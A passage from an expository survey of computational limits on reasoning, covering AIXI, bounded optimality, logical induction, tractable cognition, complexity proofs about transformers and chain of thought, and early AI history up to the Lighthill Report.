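A reasoner could avoid inference if it had every answer stored in advance. Aaronson considers this possibility for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. He assumes, generously, that the two exchange at most 10²⁰ bits. A machine could then pass by using a table that lists a suitable reply for every possible conversation up to that length. But the table would need something like 2 to the power of 10²⁰ entries, and physicists estimate that no observable process can involve more than roughly 10¹²² bits.

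The table could never exist, but it is finite, so it is a computable function in Turing's sense. This undermines any argument that the limits of computability prevent machines from passing the test, such as the one the physicist Roger Penrose made from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. According to Aaronson, Penrose would do better to claim that any program that passes needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. That claim is at least coherent, but it has no compelling evidence and no prospect of a proof.

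The table also comes up in the dispute over the philosopher John Searle's argument that a program could pass the test without understanding anything. Many critics replied that the argument encourages people to picture something as crude as the table. A compact program that gave the same replies quickly would need to represent concepts and reason with them, and the critics see no good reason to deny that such a program understands. If they are right, two systems that give identical replies can differ in whether they have a mind, depending on whether their size grows exponentially. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. His own conclusion, that anyone who says no machine could pass must make a claim about resources, is narrower and harder to dispute.

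### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Some theorists have deliberately set computing costs aside to ask what an ideal reasoner would do. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict any sequence of data without knowing where it came from. Imagine a computer that runs random coin flips as its program. The prior probability of a sequence x is the chance that the output starts with x:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

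The sum covers every program p whose output starts with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so shorter programs count for much more. To predict the next bit, the reasoner compares the total weight of the programs that continue x with 1 to the total weight of those that continue it with 0.

Solomonoff proved that these predictions approach the true probabilities whenever some program can compute those probabilities. The expected squared errors add up to at most about 0.35 times the length, in bits, of the shortest description of the source. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 350, however long the sequence is.

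Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, extends the idea to an agent, AIXI, that acts and receives rewards. AIXI considers every program q that could be its environment and that fits everything it has seen so far. It then follows the policy p with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q)

where V(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect from q up to some future date. Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. What he can show is more modest: no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in one.

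No program can compute either sum, however much time it has. Some of the candidate programs run forever without producing the next output, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them. A machine can keep running the candidates and raise its estimate of the sum as more of them produce output, but it can't determine how much weight is still to come.

AIXI needs little data because Hutter gave it unlimited computation, as his discussion of encryption shows. In the RSA system, anyone who can factor a large public number can read the messages. The rule "factor the number, then decrypt" is short, so AIXI would need very little experience to learn it, but an ordinary computer would take impractically long to carry it out.

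He also designed a version that a computer could run in principle, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action. Each program proposes an action and states how much reward it expects. First, AIXItl checks every string of l_P bits to see whether it is a proof that some program never overstates its expected reward, and keeps the programs that pass. Then, before each action, it runs all of them and obeys the one that promises most. The cost is

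- about l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps once, for the proofs
- about t × 2ˡ steps for every action

Measured by the reward that programs can justify, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. But even if programs are limited to 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, there are about 10³⁰ strings of that length. A machine that ran a billion programs a second would need about 40 trillion years to choose one action. The search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

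Hutter acknowledges that AIXItl is usable at best on toy problems. He claims to have reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions", and argues that a formal theory can be a great step forward even if nobody can compute it. Simplified versions of Solomonoff's theory have led to practical methods for choosing between statistical models. But the proofs in the previous section suggest that much of the difficulty of AI lies in those computational questions.

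### The value of thinking longer

The economist Herbert Simon proposed instead to study *bounded rationality*, which assumes that time and the ability to deliberate are limited. The people and firms in his models mostly *satisfice*, meaning they set an aspiration level and stop at the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above £300,000. In their 1995 paper on designing reasoners with these limits, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian grant that satisficing describes many real decisions, but object that it gives no general guidance on how to build a good decision-maker.

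In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary rationality, which he called Type I, from *Type II rationality*, which means maximising expected utility after taking into account the resources used in deliberation. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a way to control a program's reasoning by treating each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the eventual decision minus the loss from the time it takes.

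For example, suppose a doctor rates treatment A at 10 and treatment B at 8. Another hour with the patient's records would change her rating of B to either 14 or 2, with equal probability. If it rises to 14, she will switch to B and gain 4. If it falls to 2, she will choose A, as she would have done anyway. The expected gain is ½ × 4 = 2. If an hour's delay does the patient 1 unit of harm, she should keep reading, for a net gain of 1. If it does 3, she should start treatment A now. If the hour could only change B's rating to 9 or 7, she would choose A in either case, so reading on would gain nothing.

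A program that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. Suppose each hour raises or lowers B's rating by 1.5. One hour cannot change the decision, so by itself it is worth nothing. But if both of two hours raise the rating, B reaches 11 and beats A by 1. The chance of that is one in four, so the two hours together are worth 0.25, before subtracting anything for the time they take. To see this, the program has to consider sequences of computations, which takes more time. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best computation is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Wefald's programs used quick estimates, with no guarantee that these were the best available.

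### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian's solution is to judge the whole program and not its individual decisions. Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and E the environments it may face. A *bounded-optimal* program is

l_opt = the program l in L_M with the highest V(l, M, E)

where V is the expected value of everything the agent does, at the moment it does it. Any time the program spends deciding what to think about already counts in V, so there is no further level of reasoning to optimise. In tournament chess, a program that always searches to the end of the game would find the perfect move long after losing on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score under tournament rules. The definition therefore asks only for something that exists, although it does not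 say how to find it. Russell and Subramanian remark that they are not yet ready to announce the best chess program.

They do find the best program for simpler tasks, such as sorting mail. Suppose a machine has a quick procedure that reads an address in one second and is right 80 per cent of the time, and a slow one that takes four seconds and is right 95 per cent of the time. It can run either or both, and when time runs out it uses the better answer it has. If it has no answer, it scores zero. The table gives the expected score, minus any penalty for time.

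| Time pressure | Quick only | Slow only | Quick, then slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline at 3 seconds | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Deadline at 4 seconds | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Each second costs 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Deadline equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.795 |

Russell and Subramanian prove that with a known deadline, the best program runs only the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If each second of running time instead lowers the answer's value by a fixed amount, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest accuracy after that deduction. When the deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in sequence may be better, because a quick one can supply an answer if the program is interrupted early.

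Exact bounded optimality is difficult to achieve on harder tasks, so they also define a weaker standard. A program is *asymptotically* bounded-optimal if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does as well as the best program on the original machine for all sufficiently hard problems. They show how to meet this standard without knowing the deadline. The program runs a version of itself designed for one second, then versions for two, four, eight and so on. If the interruption comes after 30 seconds, the eight-second version has finished and the sixteen-second one has not. A machine four times as fast could have finished a version designed for the full 30 seconds, so a speedup of at most about four makes up for not knowing the deadline. This is small compared with the exponential computing time that AIXItl needs.

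### Logical induction

The mail sorter's designers know how accurate each procedure is, but a mathematician considering an unproved conjecture has no such figures. Probability theory cannot provide a degree of belief in the conjecture either, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues address this with *logical induction*, which treats beliefs as prices in a market.

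Every mathematical statement has a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. Each day the reasoner sets a price for each share, and a slow theorem prover releases more proved statements. Traders buy and sell at these prices, using any strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose market no such trader can exploit.

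Good habits of belief follow from this one condition. If the price of a statement swung between 30 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so the price must eventually settle. If the reasoner kept pricing the statement that the nth digit of π is a 7 at 20 cents as n increased, a trader could keep selling it shares that pay out only a tenth of the time. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some efficient method can predict the digits. The condition is weaker than the ban on Dutch books because it allows a bookmaker who has computed one digit to win a bet on it, and rules out only efficient strategies whose winnings grow without limit.

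Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover, but their algorithm is not practical. By their own account, it uses its resources inefficiently and does not select which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the known bounds on how long that takes are poor. They leave its running time unspecified, and no program can calculate in general how close the prices are to their final values. Such a program could be used to assemble a complete and consistent set of answers to every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Logical induction thus relaxes probability theory's requirements for a limited reasoner's beliefs, but a reasoner with a deadline could not use the algorithm to form those beliefs.

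### Tractable cognition

The brain is a physical system, so its computing power is limited too. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) examines the idea that this limit constrains human mental capacities, and therefore which psychological theories can be true. A theory is wrong if it requires people to compute a function that no brain could compute in a realistic time.

Many psychologists have taken "tractable" to mean solvable in polynomial time. Van Rooij argues that this could exclude correct theories, and proposes *fixed-parameter tractability*. A problem meets this standard if some method solves it in at most

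f(k) × nᶜ

steps, where n is the size of the problem, c is a constant, and k is some feature of the problem, such as the number of symptoms a patient has. The function f may grow exponentially. Heckerman's method for QMR-DT is an example, because its running time is exponential only in the number of positive findings. A mind that used it could cope with thousands of diseases as long as each patient had few symptoms.

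Experiments give this version some support. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews studies of how people form categories, interpret sentences and reason about one another. In several cases the polynomial-time version of the thesis failed and the fixed-parameter version held. In one case of social reasoning, however, the problems people found hardest were not the ones with the highest computational complexity. The fixed-parameter version is also easier to satisfy, because a theorist can look for a convenient k. A proper test has to show that k is small in the situations people face.

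A common objection is that an intractable theory can still describe what the mind is trying to achieve, while quick rules of thumb get close enough to the theory's answers. Van Rooij and her collaborators reply that approximation is often intractable too, as Dagum and Luby proved for Bayesian networks. If no fast method can come close to the theory's answers on every problem, then a fast rule of thumb must sometimes be far off, and on those problems the theory does not describe what people do. The two may still agree on everyday problems, in which case the theorist should say what is special about those problems and restrict the theory to them. *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, by van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, takes this approach with a model of how people draw analogies, looking for restrictions on its inputs that would make it tractable.

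Some psychologists say that people only behave *as if* they performed the rational calculation, so its difficulty does not matter. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2018) examine several meanings of "as if" and conclude that the difficulty matters under all of them. If it means that people's answers match the theory's, for example, the brain must still produce those answers in the time available, whatever method it uses.

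Another defence is that evolution did the difficult computing in advance. It may have given people simple rules suited to their surroundings, specialised mental modules, or a near-optimal way of using limited brainpower. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that each of these proposals only moves the intractable problem from the mind to evolution, which would have had to find the right design among an enormous number of possibilities. An engineer looking for a bounded-optimal program faces the same difficulty. Evolution may have found a design that was only good enough, but psychologists who predict behaviour by assuming the best design would then need another justification for that assumption.

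## Proofs about language models: what more steps of reasoning add

Unlike the mail sorter in the previous section, which could spend four seconds on an address when the deadline allowed, a language model can't spend extra steps on a single token. It performs the same number of sequential steps for each token, whether the question is easy or hard, and can do more only by writing more tokens. Theorists have proved a good deal about what a longer chain of thought adds, and experimenters have tested the chain's effect by removing it.

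### A fixed number of layers

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from earlier positions, a step called *attention*, and then does a small calculation of its own. The model processes all positions in a layer at the same time, but it must finish one layer before starting the next. The number of sequential steps therefore depends on the number of layers, which the designers fix before training. A longer prompt adds more parallel calculations to each layer without adding sequential steps. Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 64 layers whether the prompt is ten words long or ten thousand.

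Theorists describe this with *circuits*, networks of gates that each combine true-or-false inputs into one output. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class *TC⁰* contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve, meaning depth that stays the same as the input grows. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and *majority*, which outputs true when more than half of its inputs are true, and a gate can take any number of inputs.

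William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that everything a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute in producing one token is in TC⁰. Their proof assumes the model stores each number with about log n bits for an input of n tokens, which is enough to count up to n. Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits and rounds after every operation. For that case, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit, the class AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares these two classes with a third, NC¹, whose circuits may get slowly deeper as the input grows.

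| Class | Gates | Depth | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | AND, OR, NOT with any number of inputs | constant | add two n-digit binary numbers | tell whether the number of ones is odd (proved) |
| TC⁰ | the same, plus majority | constant | count, multiply, divide, sort | compose shuffles of five objects (conjectured) |
| NC¹ | AND, OR, NOT with two inputs | proportional to log n | compose shuffles of any fixed number of objects | |

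### Composing shuffles

Five cards lie in a row, in the order A B C D E. One shuffle, s, swaps the first two cards, and another, t, moves the first card to the end. Doing s and then t gives A C D E B, while t and then s gives C B D E A, so the order matters. There are 120 possible shuffles of five cards. Carrying out a list of a thousand shuffles one by one gives the final arrangement, but it takes a thousand steps.

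Some lists of shuffles have a shortcut. If every shuffle repeats t some number of times, the result depends only on the remainder when the total number of repeats is divided by five. A constant-depth circuit with majority gates can compute that remainder. Such circuits can also work out the result of any list of shuffles of four cards, because these shuffles break down into a few stages that each reduce to counting.

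Nobody has found a constant-depth method for composing a long list of shuffles of five cards. A program can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, so that 1,024 shuffles become 512, then 256, and after ten rounds a single one. But every doubling of the list adds a round, so a long enough list needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers can carry out. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is as hard as any in NC¹, because a shallow circuit can translate every other problem in the class into a list of shuffles. A constant-depth method for five cards would therefore make TC⁰ and NC¹ equal. Theorists widely believe that the two classes differ but have not proved it, so it is also unproved that a transformer with log n bits per number cannot compose long lists of shuffles in one pass.

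### One gate per token

Li and colleagues proved that a chain of thought removes this limit. If a circuit with T gates solves a problem, a transformer of fixed depth can solve it with a chain of about T tokens, where T can grow as any polynomial in the length of the input.

In this construction, the model writes the value of one gate per token. For example, a circuit might have two inputs, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and two gates. The first gate is NOT x₁, and the second is the AND of x₂ and the first gate's output. The numbers that mark each position in the text also record which gate comes next and where to find its inputs. To write its first token, the model uses attention to fetch x₁, flips it, and writes 1. It then fetches x₂ and the token it has just written, computes 1 AND 1, and writes 1, which is the circuit's output. The same method works for a circuit with a thousand gates in a row. Each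 new token needs only a few layers because the model can read the earlier results in the text.

Transformers can thus solve every tractable problem with polynomially long chains. To track the cards, they only need to write down the arrangement after each shuffle. But a chain adds nothing if its length T grows no faster than log n. A chain of T yes-or-no tokens has only 2ᵀ possible contents, and for such short chains 2ᵀ is at most polynomial in n. A small, shallow circuit can therefore try all of them at once and keep the one the transformer would write.

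Li and colleagues tested the idea by training small transformers from scratch. Worked chains give a model more information during training than final answers alone, so they added a control in which the training data gave the correct running result at every position, but the model could not write these results down and read them back. On shuffles of five objects, models without a chain mostly scored about 20 per cent, no better than chance, while models with a chain solved the task. On addition modulo 7, which TC⁰ circuits can do, shallow models in the control group also did well on lists of reasonable length.

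The theorem is limited as a guide to real models because it allows a different transformer for each input length, with the circuit already built into its position markers. It shows what some transformer could do, but does not show whether training would find that transformer.

### More layers and diffusion

Adding layers is another way to get more steps. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a task in which a model follows a trail through a text. At each hop, the model finds the last earlier appearance of the current symbol and moves to the symbol after it. The number of layers needed for k hops is proportional to log k, since each added layer can double the number of hops covered. The argument that fewer layers are not enough rests partly on a conjecture about parallel computing. Small transformers trained on the task needed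 about the predicted number of layers and learned a similar doubling method.

Even this does not seem to be enough for other problems. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem inherently serial if no circuit of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of log n. Li and colleagues use the same term for composing shuffles, but that problem does not meet this definition because pairing solves it in log n rounds. The standard candidate is computing the output of a given circuit, where each gate depends on earlier ones and nobody knows how to skip ahead. The existence of inherently serial problems is also widely believed but unproved.

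Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with Sudoku. In a set of easy puzzles, a solver can fill many blanks independently, while in a hard puzzle each blank may depend on the others. The easy set and the hard puzzle may take the same number of operations, so a FLOP count doesn't distinguish them, but extra processors speed up only the easy set. They hypothesize that progress on many important problems, including physical simulation, planning and mathematical questions, requires more sequential steps as well as more parallel computation. They grant that their arguments concern the worst case, that a parallel method may handle most cases in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

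Liu and colleagues' new theorem concerns *diffusion models*, which produce images, and sometimes text, by removing noise from a random starting point over many steps. If the network that removes the noise is in TC⁰, the whole model can only solve problems in TC⁰, even with infinitely many steps run one after another. This is because the error shrinks in proportion to d/T, where T is the number of steps and d measures the complexity of the output. For an answer of fixed size, a fixed number of steps therefore gets close enough, and a fixed number of passes through a constant-depth network still has constant depth. They note that in practice, image quality levels off at about 300 steps, and one diffusion model for text did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

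The theorem does not cover outputs whose complexity grows with the problem, or networks that are badly trained or trained for a different objective. It therefore does not rule out He and colleagues' view that denoising steps can serve as a chain if their number grows with the input. Unlike a model that produces a single short answer, a model that repeatedly revises a long text could keep intermediate results in its drafts.

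### One long chain or many short ones

A developer can use extra compute to have a model write one long chain of reasoning, or many short ones followed by a majority vote. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on a maze-like task. The model receives a list of links between numbered points, a start and two possible destinations, and must identify which destination is connected to the start. A single chain of polynomial length is enough, because the model can explore the links step by step. But if each chain has a fixed length, even a vote among polynomially many of them does little better than chance on large mazes. Many fixed-length chains plus a vote still amount to a constant-depth circuit, so the proof relies only on the conjecture that TC⁰ cannot solve this kind of problem.

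The proof for chains of intermediate length needs a further assumption about how a model reasons, that each step can look up the neighbours of only one point. Suppose the links form two separate paths of length 100. A chain with 99 lookups can always find the answer, but one with 49 is right exactly half the time, because explorations from the two ends need not meet. Taking a vote among a million of these shorter chains would therefore be no better than guessing.

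The long chain can keep its advantage even when the short ones could in principle reach the destination. In a second kind of maze, each junction has two branches that look the same at the start and lead to the next junction, but one is twice as long as the other. A chain just long enough for the shortest route reaches the destination only if it guesses right at every junction, which happens about once in a thousand tries with ten junctions and once in a million with twenty. The other chains have to guess the destination, and their votes outweigh those of the few that reached it. Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that the number of chains a vote needs grows exponentially with the number of junctions, even if each chain is almost one and a half times the length of the shortest route. A single chain slightly more than twice the length of the shortest route almost always succeeds.

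The assumption about lookups is plausible but unproved. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a small transformer trained on the task and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. Over part of the range, a slightly shorter chain needed many more samples to reach the same accuracy. They also cite mathematics benchmarks on which longer chains scored higher than majority votes that used the same number of tokens.

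### How long a chain must be

*Reasoning About Reasoning*, by Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), gives lower limits on the length of a chain of reasoning. These limits rest on the idea that a model can use only a limited amount of information about its input for each token. Wherever the text is cut, only a summary with a fixed number of bits, plus a fixed number of individual tokens, may pass from the part before the cut to the part after it.

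Under this assumption, three problems need chains that grow at least in proportion to the input:

- deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros
- deciding whether two numbers in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of a given number
- deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links

The proof constructs pairs of inputs that have different answers but give the model identical information at every step of a short chain of reasoning. The model therefore writes the same chain for both and must get at least one wrong.

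A single majority gate solves the ones-and-zeros problem, so by the TC⁰ analysis a transformer needs no chain for it. That analysis lets attention take an exact average over the whole input, while Tomlinson and colleagues assume that too little information gets through. Deciding whether the number of ones is odd, by contrast, is easy under their assumption but impossible in AC⁰. Whether a simple problem needs a chain can therefore depend on how the transformer is idealised, and only tests on trained models can show which idealisation is closer to reality. In such tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used reasoning tokens roughly in proportion to input size on all three problems, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more. The chain lengths and the failures under a tight token budget both fit the theory. The models also often wrote far more than the minimum, so shorter chains may be possible in practice.

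Compute grows faster than the length of the chain, because every new token attends to all the earlier ones. For an input of n tokens, a chain whose length is proportional to n takes at least about n² operations. A chain of thought also does not make the intractable problems in earlier sections tractable. As Tomlinson and colleagues point out, an ordinary computer can simulate the model and its chain, so if a polynomially long chain could solve an NP-hard problem, an ordinary computer could solve it in polynomial time. Unless such a polynomial-time method exists, no chain of practical length can do exact inference in every Bayesian network.

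Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that however long a model's chain of thought is, a sufficiently longer one can solve more problems. For inputs of length n, any reasonable chain length r(n) of at least n, and any ε > 0, some problems can be solved in r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not in any fixed multiple of r(n) steps. For example, chains of n^1.01 steps can solve some problems that chains with length proportional to n cannot.

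The proof uses an old theorem that ordinary computers can solve more problems when they have more time. A transformer can simulate a computer with about one token per step, and a computer can simulate a transformer's chain of length r in at most r³ steps. If chains of length n⁹ could solve no more problems than chains of length n, a computer could solve in n³ steps any problem it can solve in n⁹, which the theorem rules out.

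Le and colleagues get from n⁹ down to n^1.01 by adding meaningless symbols to the end of the input, which makes a chain of the same length shorter relative to the input. If chains of length n and n^1.01 were equally powerful, padding would make n^1.01 equal in power to n^1.02, then to n^1.03, and so on up to n⁹. Unlike the claims about TC⁰ and NC¹, this result does not depend on an unproved conjecture, although it assumes particular forms of attention and numerical precision. The proof does not show which everyday problems benefit from the extra steps.

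### Erasing the chain

He and colleagues tested how much trained models depend on their chains of thought. They let a model finish its reasoning, replaced that reasoning with text that did not depend on it, such as filler, and made the model answer immediately. The model has then made only a fixed number of useful passes, so its accuracy cannot exceed the task's *ceiling*, their term for the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of comparable size can reach.

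They first trained small transformers to compose lists drawn from the 60 shuffles of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, accuracy on long lists without a chain can be no higher than 1/60, or 0.0167, the same as random guessing. With their chains, the models got every list right, for lists of up to 128 shuffles. With the chains erased, they scored between 0.0148 and 0.0188. Models trained to write down only every second or fourth result did no better than guessing.

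Models trained without a chain kept track of only about the first 8 shuffles in a list if they had two layers, about 30 if they had four, and about 110 if they had eight. This matches the theory, but training can also fail to find a solution that exists. For another set of 60 operations, a constant-depth circuit could get every answer right, yet four-layer models trained without a chain got only one in four right on lists of 128.

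For larger models, He and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on problems from mathematics competitions. These came from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. On MATH-500, replacing the chain with filler lowered the models' accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 one.

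Further tests changed the chain without erasing it. Shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 0.045. Shuffling its individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain did, even though 33 to 45 per cent of the shuffled chains still contained the answer. When He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B only the first part of its chain on the 2024 AIME, it scored about as well as it would have by copying any answer already in that part.

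| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy | Chains that already contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| first 25% | 0.133 | 0.158 |
| first 50% | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| first 75% | 0.600 | 0.683 |

These results are good evidence that the models do their computation in the chain. They don't show that the models had to, because nobody knows the best score a model could reach on AIME or MATH-500 without one. Another reason for caution comes from He and colleagues, who described the shuffling task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain, none scored above 0.030, even on lists of four shuffles, which take only two rounds of pairing. The models did just as badly on two sets of operations that constant-depth circuits can combine. A limit on depth cannot explain those failures, so the models must never have learned to do the task in one pass.

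### Which tasks benefit

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three models on five standard tests, with and without chain-of-thought reasoning. It used 800 questions from each test except HumanEval, which has 164. The models either had to answer directly, usually within 32 tokens, or could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first without reasoning and then with it.

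| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

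A chain of reasoning greatly improved results in mathematics but hardly mattered for questions that mostly test knowledge, where Kurtulush had expected it to do harm. The only large loss was in programming, where the smallest model got worse with a chain, though the largest got much better. The comparison on that test is less clean because he allowed 256 tokens for direct answers, since a function can't be written in a few tokens.

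He explains the pattern by serial depth. The mathematics problems need steps that build on one another, while most of the knowledge questions need only a lookup. The explanation is reasonable, but his classification of the questions is rough. When another language model sorted them by type, its agreement with his labels was 0.293, well below his target of 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models may also have seen some of the science questions in training, which would make direct answers look better than they should.

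The theorem that inspired the study does not apply at this scale. In 2024 Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that a transformer with L layers cannot carry out certain chains of L dependent steps when the prompt is long enough. Kurtulush calculates that for Qwen-2.5-7B the prompt would need about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps and the model has 28 layers, so no theorem rules out that some network of that depth could answer them directly.

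These models may fail because developers train them to explain their working, which leaves them little practice at answering directly, but practice alone doesn't seem to be enough. Kurtulush cites a 2021 experiment in which researchers trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give only the final answers to GSM8K problems. It got 5.2 per cent right, against 20.6 per cent when trained to write out the steps. A network that could do the calculation in one pass may exist, but ordinary training did not produce one.

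### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which argued that reasoning models fail on problems beyond a certain complexity, however much reasoning they are allowed. The team tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

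The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones, at around ten discs for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point they began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution method did not help much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed after a few in a river-crossing puzzle, which suggests that the number of moves was not the only difficulty.

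Critics answered within days. Alex Lawsen wrote a short reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited the model Claude Opus as co-author. He pointed out that the full list of moves for large towers would not fit into the models' output. He also noted that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of travellers in a boat that holds three, so the test had counted unsolvable puzzles as failures. When he asked models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, they wrote one.

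The output limit explains only part of the collapse. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, which at ten tokens per move is about 330,000 tokens, far above the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which would fit. Small error rates may matter more with ten discs. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would complete all 1,023 moves in about 36 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent accuracy per move, it would succeed about once in 29,000 attempts. A model can avoid this problem by writing a program that a computer then runs without error, though it could also have memorised such a well-known program.

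*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated two of Apple's puzzles in July 2025. Apple's conclusion held up on the Tower of Hanoi, where the models still began to fail at about eight discs even when they could solve it in stages. It did not hold up on river crossings, since the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that they had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not write long chains of reasoning by default. Their program gave the model the strategy and the current position, asked for one move at a time, and took votes among repeated answers to catch errors. The researchers had therefore already divided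 the problem into easy steps, whereas the Apple team had asked each model to keep track of the whole solution by itself.

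## The historical record from 1956 to Sutton's essay of 2019

AI programmers ran into the limits on inference before theorists had proved most of the results in the earlier sections. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs by working backwards from a theorem towards statements already stored in it. The tree of possible steps in such a search grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so even a much faster computer can search only a few steps further.

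### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion on whether to fund AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In his survey, the main part of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he identified one general cause of the field's disappointments, which was that researchers had not allowed for the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge as a program holds more of them. He wrote that in automatic theorem proving this growth quickly cancelled out the benefit of faster computers.

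Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when their designers put in a great deal of human knowledge about the problem. His best example was Dendral, which inferred molecular structures from mass spectrometer readings and relied on a very careful study of how the two are related. He considered this dependence a serious setback for anyone who hoped for general methods. He also thought the large sums spent on machine recognition of ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". The report damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade.

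The computer scientist John McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, answered that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. But he did not dispute that successful programs needed detailed knowledge, and he thought the real problem was how to represent it in a computer. In 1973, AI's first two decades gave good reason to conclude that knowledge mattered more than computation, the opposite of Sutton's conclusion in 2019.

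### Moravec and McCarthy on raw power

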